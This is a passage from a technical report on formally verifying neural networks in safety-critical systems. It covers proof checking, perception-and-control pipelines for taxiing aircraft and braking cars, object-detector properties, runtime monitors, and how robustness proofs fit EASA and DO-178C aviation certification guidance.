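At ε = 0.14, the query is whether any input in the box has y ≤ 0. Where x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, y equals x₁ − x₂ − 0.1. Adding the bounds x₁ ≥ 0.46 and −x₂ ≥ −0.34, each with multiplier 1, gives y ≥ 0.02, which contradicts y ≤ 0. Where x₁ + x₂ is above 1, y equals 0.9 − 2x₂, and multiplying −x₂ ≥ −0.34 by 2 gives y ≥ 0.22, another contradiction. A checker only has to confirm the arithmetic and that the two cases cover the whole box. It does not have to check how the verifier found the split or the multipliers.

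Marabou can produce checkable proofs for several piecewise-linear functions, including ReLU. Its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors. Another checker, written in Imandra (a language that supports formal proofs about programs), computes exactly but runs more slowly. The proof grows with the number of cases, which can double with each ReLU. An independent checker removes the need to trust the verifier's search, but it does not detect errors in the query, the exported file or the running program.

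George and colleagues address more of the chain with TorchLean, which defines networks inside the proof assistant Lean. Lean uses the same definition to run the network and to prove things about it, and can interpret that definition with exact or 32-bit numbers. Outside verifiers can supply bounds, which Lean checks before accepting. But a developer has to write or import the network in TorchLean's terms. She can use graphics-processor routines for speed, but George and colleagues treat those as outside the proof.

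A developer can also verify the C code directly. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and allowed 15 minutes of processor time for each program. On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so about a fifth of their definite answers were wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. The best verifiers that treat networks as functions on real numbers can handle more than a million units for some properties.

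In the same study, Manino and colleagues translated competition benchmarks into C and reran the known counterexamples. At least one counterexample still worked for 206 of the 208 violated properties, which is some reassurance about those real-number verifiers. However, the test covered only violated properties, so it would not detect a proof that becomes false in C.

### A record that lets someone repeat the proof

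A statement that "the network was verified at ε = 0.14" gives an assessor nothing to rerun. For the example network, a usable record would contain the following:

| Item | Entry | Reason to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | The ONNX file and its hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents | A single changed weight gives a different hash |
| Operator-set version | The ONNX opset in the file | The same operator can compute something else in another version |
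| Arithmetic | Real numbers, or a floating-point format with its rounding rule and order of operations | A proof over real numbers does not cover rounding |
| Tool | Version, settings and any external solver | A later release may correct a soundness bug |
| Query | The complete VNN-LIB file, its version and its hash | One reversed comparison changes the question |
| Verdict | "Unsat", with the time limit and hardware | A slower computer may time out |
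| Proof object | The two cases, their multipliers and the checker's version | Someone can check the result without trusting the verifier |

If the verdict is "sat", the record needs the counterexample instead of the proof object, along with the software that evaluated it. The 2026 competition fixed the evaluation environment as ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline results repeatable only in that environment, and that another correct implementation could classify them differently.

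To connect the proof to a product, the assessor needs the hashes of the model file and the installed program, the version of the software that runs the network, and the processor type. The model file's hash is not enough because that software may fuse layers or reorder additions each time it loads the file, without changing the file.

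## A verified network inside a perception and control pipeline

Even a program that computes exactly the verified function is only one part of a vehicle. In a car that brakes for obstacles, information travels in a loop:

world → sensor → preprocessing → network → post-processing → tracking → controller → world

A proof about the network covers one of these links, usually for a single image. A developer can extend it to a claim about the car only if certain conditions hold at every link.

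| Link | Task | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| World | Supplies the road, the obstacles and the weather | Conditions stay within the ODD |
| Sensor | Turns the scene into pixels | Every image lies in the domain of the proof |
| Preprocessing | Crops, shrinks and rescales the image | The property describes the image after these steps |
| Network | Estimates a distance or draws boxes | The running program matches the verified function |
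| Post-processing | Drops weak and duplicate boxes | The property still holds for the boxes that remain |
| Tracking | Combines several frames | Errors end before the tracker loses the object |
| Controller | Brakes or steers | The action is right despite the permitted error, and comes in time |

Preprocessing can change the meaning of a perturbation set. In the taxiing study described below, the program shifts each image's brightness so that its average pixel value is 0.5. Brightening the whole camera image evenly then has no effect (unless some pixels reach white), while changing one pixel shifts all the others slightly.

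Tracking matters because a proof about one frame does not limit how many consecutive frames can go wrong. At 30 metres per second and 20 frames a second, a car travels 1.5 metres per frame. If it has 5 metres to spare beyond its stopping distance, it can miss an obstacle in three consecutive frames and still stop in time, but not in four.

### Why a camera breaks the simple loop

In the section on reachability, the network received the true state, such as a distance and a speed. With a camera, the next state is

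sₖ₊₁ = g(sₖ, f(P(sₖ, eₖ)))

where f is the network with its controller, g is the model of the vehicle, and P(s, e) is the image that the camera takes in state s and surroundings e. The surroundings include the weather, the paint on the car ahead and everything else in view. Nobody has a formula for P. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead", which people understand but which does not define a set for a verifier.

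Researchers therefore replace P, or both P and the perception network, with something they can analyse. The proof holds for the real system only as far as the replacement matches it.

### A learned generator in place of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a small aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second with a camera on its wing. A network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line in metres and its heading error θ in degrees. The steering angle is −0.74p − 0.44θ degrees.

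They trained a generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, each shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels. It takes p, θ and two more numbers for other variation, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. They connected the generator's output to the perception network's input, which gave them one network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. They then divided the range of p and θ into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each, and computed which cells the aircraft could enter next. For starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the reachable set shrank within 16 seconds to a region near the centre line. For starts near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, they could not prove that it stays on the runway.

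Katz and colleagues checked how well the generated images match the simulator's by using a verifier to find the closest generated image to each training image. In the worst match for their chosen generator, an edge line was slightly tilted. But all the training images came from one 200-metre stretch of one runway, so this check cannot detect that rain is missing from the generated images.

They also narrowed the domain after their first verification results showed that the generator often produced flawed images when the two extra numbers were near their limits of −1 and 1. The new limits, −0.8 and 0.8, remove 36% of the possible pairs. The match with the training images was almost as close as before, so the change seems reasonable, but an assessor should know about it.

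A developer could account for the remaining mismatch between generated and real images in the proof. If every real image lies within a distance r of a generated image for the same state, and the error bound holds for every generated image under any change of up to r, then the bound also covers the real images. The first condition would still need evidence from real images.

Cai and colleagues tightened the analysis by combining the vehicle's motion with the network and treating several time steps as one large network. On the taxiing problem, the older method's final reachable set was 175% larger than theirs. They also introduced a harder problem, in which a car must stop before reaching a stationary obstacle. The older method could not prove any state safe on this problem.

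Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) returned to this braking problem in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. They divided the range of initial conditions, with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells. A network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image 20 times a second. A cell is "falsified" if a simulated run from it ended in a collision.

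| Generator | Analysis | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, new design | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Much of the improvement came from working backwards from the collision to find the states that could lead to it. Nearly all the unresolved cells in the last row are ones the researchers have not analysed yet.

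Most of the falsified cells have little to do with perception. The model car can decelerate at no more than 7.93 metres per second squared, so it needs 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. In about 32% of the states in the grid, the car cannot stop in time even if it brakes fully from the first moment.

The verification problem that was answered completely also used the less faithful image generator. The greyscale generator scored 0.449 for structural similarity to unseen simulator images, where 1 means identical, and the new colour generator scored 0.823. The colour generator's extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, so a range of their values corresponds to conditions an engineer can name. Akinwande and colleagues let these inputs change freely from frame to frame, which also covers constant lighting. But both generators imitate a simulator, and the researchers acknowledge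 that no formal guarantee links their generator's images to those from a real camera.

A developer who chooses the perception network that is easier to verify may get one that measures distance less accurately. Within 10 GPU-hours, the new analysis verified 120 cells with a small convolutional network, whose average distance error was 0.38 metres, but only 10 cells with a larger attention-based network, whose average error was 0.17 metres.

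An image generator can also produce the wrong scene. One benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues tests whether a generated image shows a vehicle at the requested distance. A second network measures that distance, so the result depends on how accurately that network measures it.

### Geometry, measured errors and error frequencies

For a simple scene, geometry can supply the missing formula. In a pinhole model, an object of width W at distance d spans fW/d pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 500, a car 1.8 metres wide spans 45 pixels at 20 metres and 18 pixels at 50 metres. If a network underestimates the width by one pixel, the calculated distance is too large by about 0.5 metres at 20 metres and 2.9 metres at 50 metres. For their idealised road, described in the section on domains, Yang and Rinard use a fuller formula of this kind for each of 1,024 pixels. This assumes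 that the scene contains only what the formula describes. Cai and colleagues regard geometric models as accurate but inapplicable to complex scenes.

A developer can also leave the images out of the proof and treat the camera and network together as a distance sensor with bounded error. The developer measures the error on test images, then proves the controller safe for every error up to the bound. The average error is not enough to set the bound, because an average of 0.38 metres allows errors of 1 metre or more in up to 38% of frames.

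The largest error in a sample is more useful, but it does not bound the errors outside the sample. As in the section on domains, if 3,000 independent test frames contain no error above 1 metre, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 0.1% of frames have such an error. At 20 frames a second, that allows one every 50 seconds on average, but the controller proof requires the error to stay within the limit in every frame.

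A confusion matrix, which counts how often the network produces each output for each true state, leads to a probabilistic claim instead. Suppose the network outputs "obstacle" for 950 of 1,000 test frames with an obstacle and "clear" for the other 50. A developer can replace the camera and network with a random choice at these frequencies, then use a probabilistic model checker to calculate the chance of reaching an unsafe state.

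If a collision requires five missed frames in a row and the errors are independent, the chance of five misses is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. If low sun causes all the misses and lasts for all five frames, the chance is one in 20. The confusion matrix is the same in both cases. The developer therefore needs to add sunlight to the model's states or show that errors in successive frames are independent.

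### Boxes, duplicates and missed objects

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, a size, a class and a confidence score. Post-processing first discards boxes with low confidence. Where several boxes overlap heavily, it keeps only the most confident one, a step called non-maximum suppression. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

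Suppression can turn a tiny change in a score into a missed object. Suppose an object extends from 0 to 100 pixels horizontally, and the detector predicts two boxes of the correct height:

| Box | Horizontal extent | IoU with the object | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 to 105 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 40 to 140 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The two boxes have an IoU of 0.48 with each other, so suppression at a threshold of 0.45 removes the less confident one. After the change, it removes the good box instead of the poor one, and the detector misses the object if a correct detection requires an IoU of at least 0.5 with the ground truth.

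A property for a detector therefore has to refer to the boxes that survive. With N for post-processing and b* for the true box, the requirement that the detector does not miss the object is:

for every x in D, some box b in N(f(x)) has the correct class and IoU(b, b*) ≥ 0.5

This formula permits any number of additional boxes. A developer who also wants to prevent braking for phantom obstacles needs a second property requiring every surviving box to match a real object.

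Verification competitions have used a weaker property. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes a benchmark based on the YOLO detector, with a much reduced network that reads images of 52 by 52 pixels and predicts 845 boxes. The property holds if at least one box in the raw output, before suppression, still predicts the object with enough confidence. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the good box in the example above would satisfy this property throughout, even though suppression removes it.

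In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) extend interval arithmetic to bound the overlap (IoU) itself. They test the method on runways and handwritten digits, where it outperforms a simpler interval method. (This team is separate from the one behind randomised smoothing.) The shared and combined areas depend on the same edges, so bounding each area separately can make the minimum IoU look too low. Suppose the true box again extends from 0 to 100, and each edge of the predicted box may move by up to 5 pixels. The true minimum IoU is 0.90. Dividing the smallest shared width, 90, by the largest combined width, 110, gives only 0.82, but no single box produces both widths.

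*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) describes certified defences for object detection as still at an early stage. It cites a runway detector that other researchers certified on crops of 128 by 128 pixels, and a smoothing method that covers both boxes and classes but runs the network 2,000 times per image. At 20 frames a second, that would be 40,000 runs a second.

Lébé and colleagues' detector limits the Lipschitz constant of its classification part. They attacked it on driving images with changes of Euclidean size up to 3, designed to make objects vanish. An ordinary detector's mean average precision, which counts both missed and false boxes, fell to 1.6 out of 100, while theirs still scored 64.9. This is a large improvement on the failure that matters for braking, but it comes from testing attacks and isn't a proof. They claim no certificate because they left the part that positions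 the boxes unconstrained and the suppression step unchanged.

A statistical guarantee is easier to obtain. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) uses an existing YOLO detector and sets how many of its boxes to report. The target is for a box of the correct class to cover at least 60% of an object, with an allowed failure rate of 10%. This kind of guarantee applies to new images from the same source, not to every altered version of one image.

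### Splitting the proof with assumptions and guarantees

Assume-guarantee reasoning connects these partial results. One proof guarantees an error bound for the network, and another assumes that bound and shows that the controller keeps the system safe. As an example, take the loop s′ = s + 0.5u from the section on reachability, and suppose s must stay between −1 and 1. The network estimates s from an image with an error e, and the controller sets u = −(s + e). The safety argument makes three claims:

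1. For every s from −1 to 1 and every image in the domain, the network's error is at most 0.1.
2. If the error is at most 0.1 at each step, the controller keeps s between −1 and 1.
3. If an image is outside the domain, a monitor detects this and starts a fallback, such as a controlled stop.

The proof of the second claim, in the section on reachability, uses s′ = 0.5s − 0.5e and proceeds one step at a time. If s starts in range, the error bound applies to the first image, so s is still in range for the second, and so on. The argument is therefore not circular, even though the error bound holds only while s is in range and s stays in range only because of the bound.

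The controller proof does not depend on how the network works. Daggitt and colleagues state theirs for any controller function with the required property, so a developer who retrains the network can keep that proof. She has to prove again that the network has the property, because even fine-tuning changes the weights, as Ullrich and colleagues point out.

The guarantee can also limit how far the network's output is from a formula. In another of the competition's benchmarks, the verifier checks whether the output of the taxiing network, with a generator supplying its input, stays within a fixed margin of a linear function of the aircraft's state. If it does, a proof about the controller can use the linear function and the margin instead of the network.

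Ullrich and colleagues do not expect formal safety proofs for complex driving systems at this stage. Splitting the argument addresses part of their doubt by making the controller proof manageable, but the first claim still needs a definition of the domain of images.

### What the monitor's errors do to the argument

Some monitors are simple and exact, such as a check that the speed is below 30 metres per second. No such check exists for whether an image is in the domain. Ullrich and colleagues recommend out-of-distribution detection, which compares the image with development data. Because similarity to that data does not establish whether an image is in the domain, the detector may flag a rare but valid image or pass one from outside the domain.

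If the monitor misses an exit from the domain, the network's error bound no longer applies. Suppose a car leaves the domain once every 100 hours and the monitor misses 5% of these exits. On average, the car drives without a valid safety argument once every 2,000 hours, however strong the proof is. A missed exit may not cause an accident, because the network may still work outside the domain, but the proof provides no evidence that it will.

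The 5% is also hard to establish. A developer can measure it for fog by testing the monitor in fog, but not for a condition nobody has thought of. If the monitor is a neural network trained on the same images, it may fail in the same conditions as the network it protects.

A monitor that wrongly rejects 0.1% of frames raises 72 false alarms an hour at 20 frames a second. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce this to fewer than one every 10,000 hours if the errors were independent. But waiting for two more frames takes 0.1 seconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres. The controller proof has to cover those frames without assuming the error bound. The fallback also needs a safety argument, since stopping in a fast lane may be more dangerous than continuing.

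### When the network and the system get different verdicts

A system can stay safe even when its network fails its property. In the loop above, an error of up to 1 still keeps s between −1 and 1, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If a verifier finds an image on which the error is 0.6, the network fails the requirement of 0.1, but the system stays safe as long as no error exceeds 1. The taxiing network is a practical example. Its estimates scatter noticeably around the true values, yet the proof that the aircraft stays on the runway succeeded for a large set of starting states. When a verifier finds a counterexample, a developer should therefore run it through the whole loop before deciding how serious it is.

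The aircraft can also leave the runway when the network's estimates are exact. Suppose it is 9.7 metres from the centre line, pointing 10 degrees outwards, and the edge of the runway is at 10 metres. The controller steers by 0.74 × 9.7 + 0.44 × 10, or about 11.6 degrees, back towards the centre. In the study's model, the aircraft then turns at about 11.7 degrees a second, so it needs 0.85 seconds to become parallel to the runway. In that time it drifts another 0.37 metres outwards and crosses the edge. A network with no error satisfies every error bound, so a stronger proof about the network could not prevent this. The developer has to change the steering rule or exclude such starting positions.

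## Formal robustness properties in aviation certification guidance

The taxiing and collision-avoidance networks in earlier sections are research problems. To put such a network into service, a manufacturer must convince a certification authority, which expects a written requirement for every function and evidence that the software meets it. A proof of a formal robustness property therefore counts towards certification only if it helps to satisfy an objective that the authority recognises.

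The design assurance level (DAL) determines how much evidence the authority expects. DAL A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, DAL C for major failures, DAL D for minor ones, and DAL E for software with no effect on safety. For conventional software, manufacturers follow DO-178C. They trace requirements to code and tests, and at the higher levels they measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise. This helps expose code that doesn't correspond to any requirement.

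Neither check works for a neural network. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2023) explains that no single weight or line of code represents a design choice that an engineer could trace to a requirement. Full structural coverage is also too easy to reach. In the example network, the input (0.2, 0.9) activates only the second ReLU, and (0.6, 0.2) activates only the first. These two tests exercise both ReLUs in both states without revealing the failure at (0.44, 0.36).

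### What DO-333 requires of a proof

In 2011, RTCA, the American body that publishes DO-178C, added DO-333, a supplement on formal methods. The supplement lets developers replace some tests with proofs if they justify the method. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, the method must be sound, and developers must state and justify their assumptions. Formal methods can eliminate "some, but not all" testing (Collins Aerospace, 2019). Some tests on the aircraft's own computer remain necessary because a proof about a program's text does not cover the hardware.

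RTCA wrote these conditions for conventional software, and today's neural network verifiers would have difficulty meeting them. ONNX has no formal semantics, most of the tools in VNN-COMP 2026 gave at least one incorrect answer, and most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic. Proofs that an independent program can check would help with soundness, but not with the other two conditions.

### From the CoDANN reports to learning assurance

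The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) first asked how far existing guidance applies to neural networks. It worked with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up. According to EASA, their first report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN, 2020), examined this as part of the wider question of allowing machine learning on board aircraft. *CoDANN II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), an updated edition of a 2021 report, developed the idea of learning assurance, a set of checks on the data, the training and the trained network for use where traceability to code no longer works.

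One of these checks concerns generalisation, meaning how much worse the network may perform in operation than it did during development. EASA gives a classical bound on this gap in its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, 2024):

gap < √((d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

In this bound, n is the number of training examples, d measures the complexity of the patterns this type of network can fit, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. With d = 10,000, a million examples and δ = 0.001, the gap could be as large as 0.23, so a network with a 1% error rate in development could have a 24% error rate in operation. Reducing the maximum gap to 0.01 would take about 1.2 billion examples. EASA, citing the first CoDANN report, concedes that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data.

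EASA suggests using a large separate test set instead, which gives a bound independent of the network's complexity. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a formal alternative from Collins that replaces statistical confidence with a mathematical guarantee. The braking-distance calculation in the section on sensitivity serves the same purpose.

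### How EASA defines stability

Issue 02 covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) or work in a team with one (Level 2). EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive guidance. Each objective is worded as something an applicant "should" do and comes with an "anticipated" means of compliance, which is EASA's current expectation of how the applicant could meet it.

EASA defines the stability of a model as "keeping input-output relations of the model under small perturbations", and gives a formula for inputs x and x′ in the input space X:

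if ‖x′ − x‖ < δ, then ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

(EASA uses δ for the input change and ε for the output change, the reverse of earlier sections.)

The formula doesn't specify who chooses δ. If the applicant may choose any positive value, every ReLU network passes. For example, the step network from the section on sensitivity satisfies the formula for ε = 0.1 if δ is 0.0001. Under EASA's objective LM-02, however, the applicant should set acceptable levels for stability and robustness in advance, and the perturbation should be representative of the operational design domain (ODD). If sensor noise can reach 0.001, δ has to be larger than that, and the step network fails because its output rises from 0 to 1 between 0.7 and 0.701.

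With δ and ε fixed, this is the score-based global robustness of Katz and colleagues, so two nearby inputs can still get different labels. The table compares EASA's terms with those of ISO/IEC.

| ISO/IEC term | Nearest counterpart in Issue 02 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Robustness "in adverse conditions" | ISO/IEC count stability as a kind of robustness, while EASA has a separate objective for each |
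| Stability | Stability of the model | ISO/IEC ask whether the output stays the same, while EASA allows it to move by less than ε |
| Sensitivity | Also stability of the model | EASA has no separate definition of sensitivity |
| Relevance | Explainability objectives | EASA uses explanations to support the case that the model has no unintended function |
| Reachability | Tests of the integrated system | None of EASA's objectives for training or implementing a model asks which states the aircraft can enter |
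| Domain of use | ODD of the AI/ML constituent | EASA attaches the ODD to the component that contains the model |

EASA also defines a learning algorithm as stable if small changes to the training data do not change the resulting network much. None of the four ISO/IEC properties covers this, because they all concern a network that has already been trained.

Cofer uses the terms in yet another way, with "stability" for small disturbances around training points and "robustness" for inputs near the boundary of the ODD. A proof that a label stays the same within a small radius of a sample image is a robustness proof to most verification researchers, but by his definitions it concerns stability. An assessor who reads that a network is "robust" should therefore ask which formula was proved.

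### Stability across the whole domain

Under EASA's objective LM-12, the applicant should verify the trained model's stability across the whole ODD. The means of compliance includes nominal cases, edge and corner cases, and "singular points", which EASA defines to include points where a function is not differentiable. A ReLU network can have such a point wherever a ReLU switches on or off. In the example network, these points form two lines, x₁ = x₂ and x₁ + x₂ = 1. Tests can sample only some points on a line, whereas the case split in the first section covers every point on the line and both sides of it.

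This objective seems better suited to proofs than to tests, but EASA discusses formal methods under the next one, LM-13, which covers robustness in adverse conditions. It calls them "promising" but says they seem "limited to local evaluations" in the current state of research. That is fair for networks that take camera images as input, but too pessimistic for networks with a few physical inputs, since verifiers have proved ACAS Xu properties over whole regions of distances, angles and speeds.

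In EASA's example of a formal method under LM-13, a solver searches for inputs that cause the network to make errors, and the developer adds these counterexamples to the training data and retrains the network. This use does not rely on proofs.

For accuracy, EASA accepts less than full coverage of the ODD. The applicant should test all pairs of ODD parameters. Ten parameters with five ranges each give 1,125 pairs of ranges, compared with nearly 9.8 million full combinations. Such tests would include fog at night but might leave out fog at night on a wet runway. For stability, EASA asks for coverage of the whole ODD, which pairwise tests do not provide.

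The stability and robustness objectives apply again to the *inference model*, the version of the network that runs on the aircraft. Under objective IMP-06, the applicant should also list the properties that must survive conversion and optimisation, and verify that they do. EASA supports formal methods most strongly here, where it expects "specific verification methods", such as formal ones, to be necessary. This is sensible because quantising a network can leave its test score unchanged but break a proved property, as rounding the example network's constant to 0.125 does. EASA adds that existing hardware guidance does not account for graphics processors, partly because their pipelines can be non-deterministic. A proof that assumes a fixed order of operations would be difficult to apply to them.

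### ForMuLA: a bearing-life estimator

The most detailed European trial of formal methods for this purpose is *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA, April 2023), a joint project of EASA and Collins. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* explains that the project's neural network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so the network does not control anything in flight.

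*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini et al., 2024) describes how Collins researchers verified a convolutional network for this kind of task. They wrote two of the network's requirements, stability and monotonicity, as mathematical properties. Monotonicity means, for example, that a bearing which shows more wear should not get a longer predicted life. Neither property requires the predictions to be accurate, since a network that predicts 500 hours for every bearing would satisfy both.

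VNN-COMP has included a version of the problem since 2022. According to Ladner and colleagues, the robustness queries alter between 2 and 16 inputs by 5% to 40%, and the monotonicity queries shift inputs by 5% to 20%. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) gives the same ranges, so the task has not become harder in four years.

Kirov and colleagues could not verify the properties efficiently over the whole domain, so they replaced each global property with local ones at the points of the test data set. They then combined abstract interpretation with simulations that search for a counterexample. They left for future work the task of bounding the error this replacement introduces, or showing by experiment that it is acceptable. Until someone does either, the proofs support LM-12 only around the tested points, although the objective covers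 the whole ODD.

EASA concluded that formal methods can help to assess stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour, but that the tools need further development, especially for networks with many inputs. Its summary does not give how many queries the tools proved, refuted or failed to finish, so a reader cannot tell from it how much of the test set the proofs covered. EASA names the stability of the trained model and of the learning algorithm as the objectives that ForMuLA addressed. A verifier can check the stability of a trained model, but the stability of the learning algorithm is harder to support with a proof about one network, because it concerns all the networks that slightly different training data would have produced.

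Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, takes a similar approach to surrogate models, which are networks that imitate a slow engineering calculation. She allows each input to vary by 5% of its value and requires every output to stay between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. For each altered input z, one number records the worst violation of these limits:

g(z) = the largest of f(z) − u and l − f(z), over all outputs

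The property holds if g is never above 0 in the box. In the example network, a 5% change around (0.6, 0.2) lets x₁ vary from 0.57 to 0.63 and x₂ from 0.19 to 0.21, so y ranges from 0.26 to 0.34. With limits of 0.25 and 0.35, the largest value of g is −0.01, so the property holds.

Surrogates suit formal verification because the original calculation supplies the correct answer, so the developer can set the bounds l and u around it. EASA accepts test data that come entirely from such a calculation. But a percentage is a poor model of sensor noise, because a box defined that way shrinks with the reading. If the noise can reach 0.02, a 5% box around a reading of 0.2 covers only half of it, and a 5% box around a reading of zero covers none.

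Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) write that certification and standards bodies advocate formal methods as a means of compliance. This claim is somewhat stronger than EASA's wording on robustness, though it fits IMP-06.

Finding a fault can be as useful to a certification case as a proof. Cofer reports that Collins and Boeing researchers used the verifier Marabou to analyse a Boeing collision-avoidance network. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction at less than 2,750 metres, but found that it does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. In a separate demonstration, Collins paired a neural planner with a conventional backup, and a monitor that predicts both aircraft's paths chose between the two plans. The safety case for such a design depends more on the monitor and the backup than on the network.

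### What MLEAP added

EASA launched a larger research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), in May 2022 with Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and Numalis. According to EASA, the project evaluated methods on three problems: transcribing air traffic control speech, using ACAS Xu to avoid collisions between drones, and inspecting images of aircraft for damage. Of these, only ACAS Xu has few enough inputs for verifiers to cover large parts of its domain.

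Robustness was one of the MLEAP project's three themes, along with representative data and generalisation. EASA reports that the consortium identified and assessed "some methods and tools" and proposed a generic development process, but assessing a method does not amount to accepting it as evidence for an approval. EASA used the early findings in Issue 02, where it still expected MLEAP to refine the means of compliance for robustness. The final report came later and feeds into EASA's rulemaking.

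Numalis, a member of the MLEAP consortium, sells a formal verification tool and helps write the ISO/IEC 24029 series. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field and do not invalidate the findings, but an assessor who cites both MLEAP and ISO/IEC should not count them as fully independent support for formal methods.

### The draft industry standard

Manufacturers usually rely on industry standards that authorities recognise, such as DO-178C. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are preparing one for machine learning, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Its first issue covers networks in aircraft and air traffic management that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze. It cannot be used for functions above DAL C.

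The standard's publication date has been uncertain. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave a target of 31 December 2026. Kirov's 2026 conference keynote, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, still described the standard as under development. An assessor should check its status before citing it as published.

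The committee's August 2025 presentation describes a performance-based approach, in which safety in machine learning means performance at set thresholds and acceptable errors. It does not mention formal methods, and the approach fits statistical evidence more naturally than proofs. In Cofer's 2023 outline of the standard, however, the developer shows the absence of unintended behaviour through generalisation, stability and robustness. A proof could support any of these, but the outline does not require one.

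### Rulemaking in Europe and research for the FAA

EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). EASA slides show that some objectives of the Concept Paper carry over unchanged and others move to different headings. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. A developer cannot claim compliance with a proposal, but it is the best indication of what EASA will require.

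In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has sponsored research on a different approach based on three "Overarching Properties". The developer argues that the specified behaviour is what people need (intent), that the system behaves as specified (correctness), and that any additional behaviour does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). The FAA's *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (2023) applies this idea to machine learning and states that it is not FAA policy. In a later report for the agency, Paul, Prince and colleagues develop the approach using the example of a system that aligns an aircraft with a runway.

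Under this approach, a developer could use a stability proof as evidence of correctness, but she would have to explain why it supports that claim, because no fixed objective would establish the connection. This gives her more freedom than EASA's list does and leaves the authority more to judge.

### Has a formal proof ever supported an approval?

None of the guidance, slides and studies discussed in this section mentions an airborne network that an authority approved on the basis of a formal robustness proof. Such a network may exist, since authorities do not always publish the evidence behind an approval. But ForMuLA, the most detailed trial, concerned maintenance on the ground, and EASA describes formal methods only as an anticipated means of compliance.

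Cofer suggests where neural networks could first be approved. At DAL D, he would treat the network largely as a black box and test it against its requirements, without requiring a proof. From DAL C up to DAL A, he would accept only simple networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, and the developer would have to justify the absence of unintended behaviour with formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data. He does not expect complex networks, such as those that process images, to meet these objectives yet.

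The draft standard applies only up to DAL C. If authorities adopted both his proposal and that limit, formal proofs would matter only at DAL C. Developers would not need proofs at lower levels and could not use the standard at higher ones, where failures have worse consequences and a proof would be more valuable.

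## What an assessor may assert from a verified property

In aviation, the certification authority decides which objective a proof can support. Many assessors in other fields have no list of such objectives, so when a verifier returns "proved", they must decide what they can sign. The proof is about a numerical formula, but readers of the assessor's statement want to know whether the system is robust in use. Getting from the proof to that conclusion takes eight premises.

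### From "proved" to "robust in use"

| Premise | Evidence | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The property expresses the requirement | A review of the query against the written requirement | The developer and a reviewer who did not write the query |
| The domain matches the intended use | Bounds on each attribute, compared with field data | The system's designer and its operator |
| The perturbation set has a justified size | Sensor measurements, a hazard analysis or human labels | The sensor manufacturer and safety engineers |
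| The required output is correct | Physics, a reference calculation or expert judgement | Specialists in the task |
| The model matches the running program | File hashes and a bound on rounding errors | The developer and the supplier of the runtime software |
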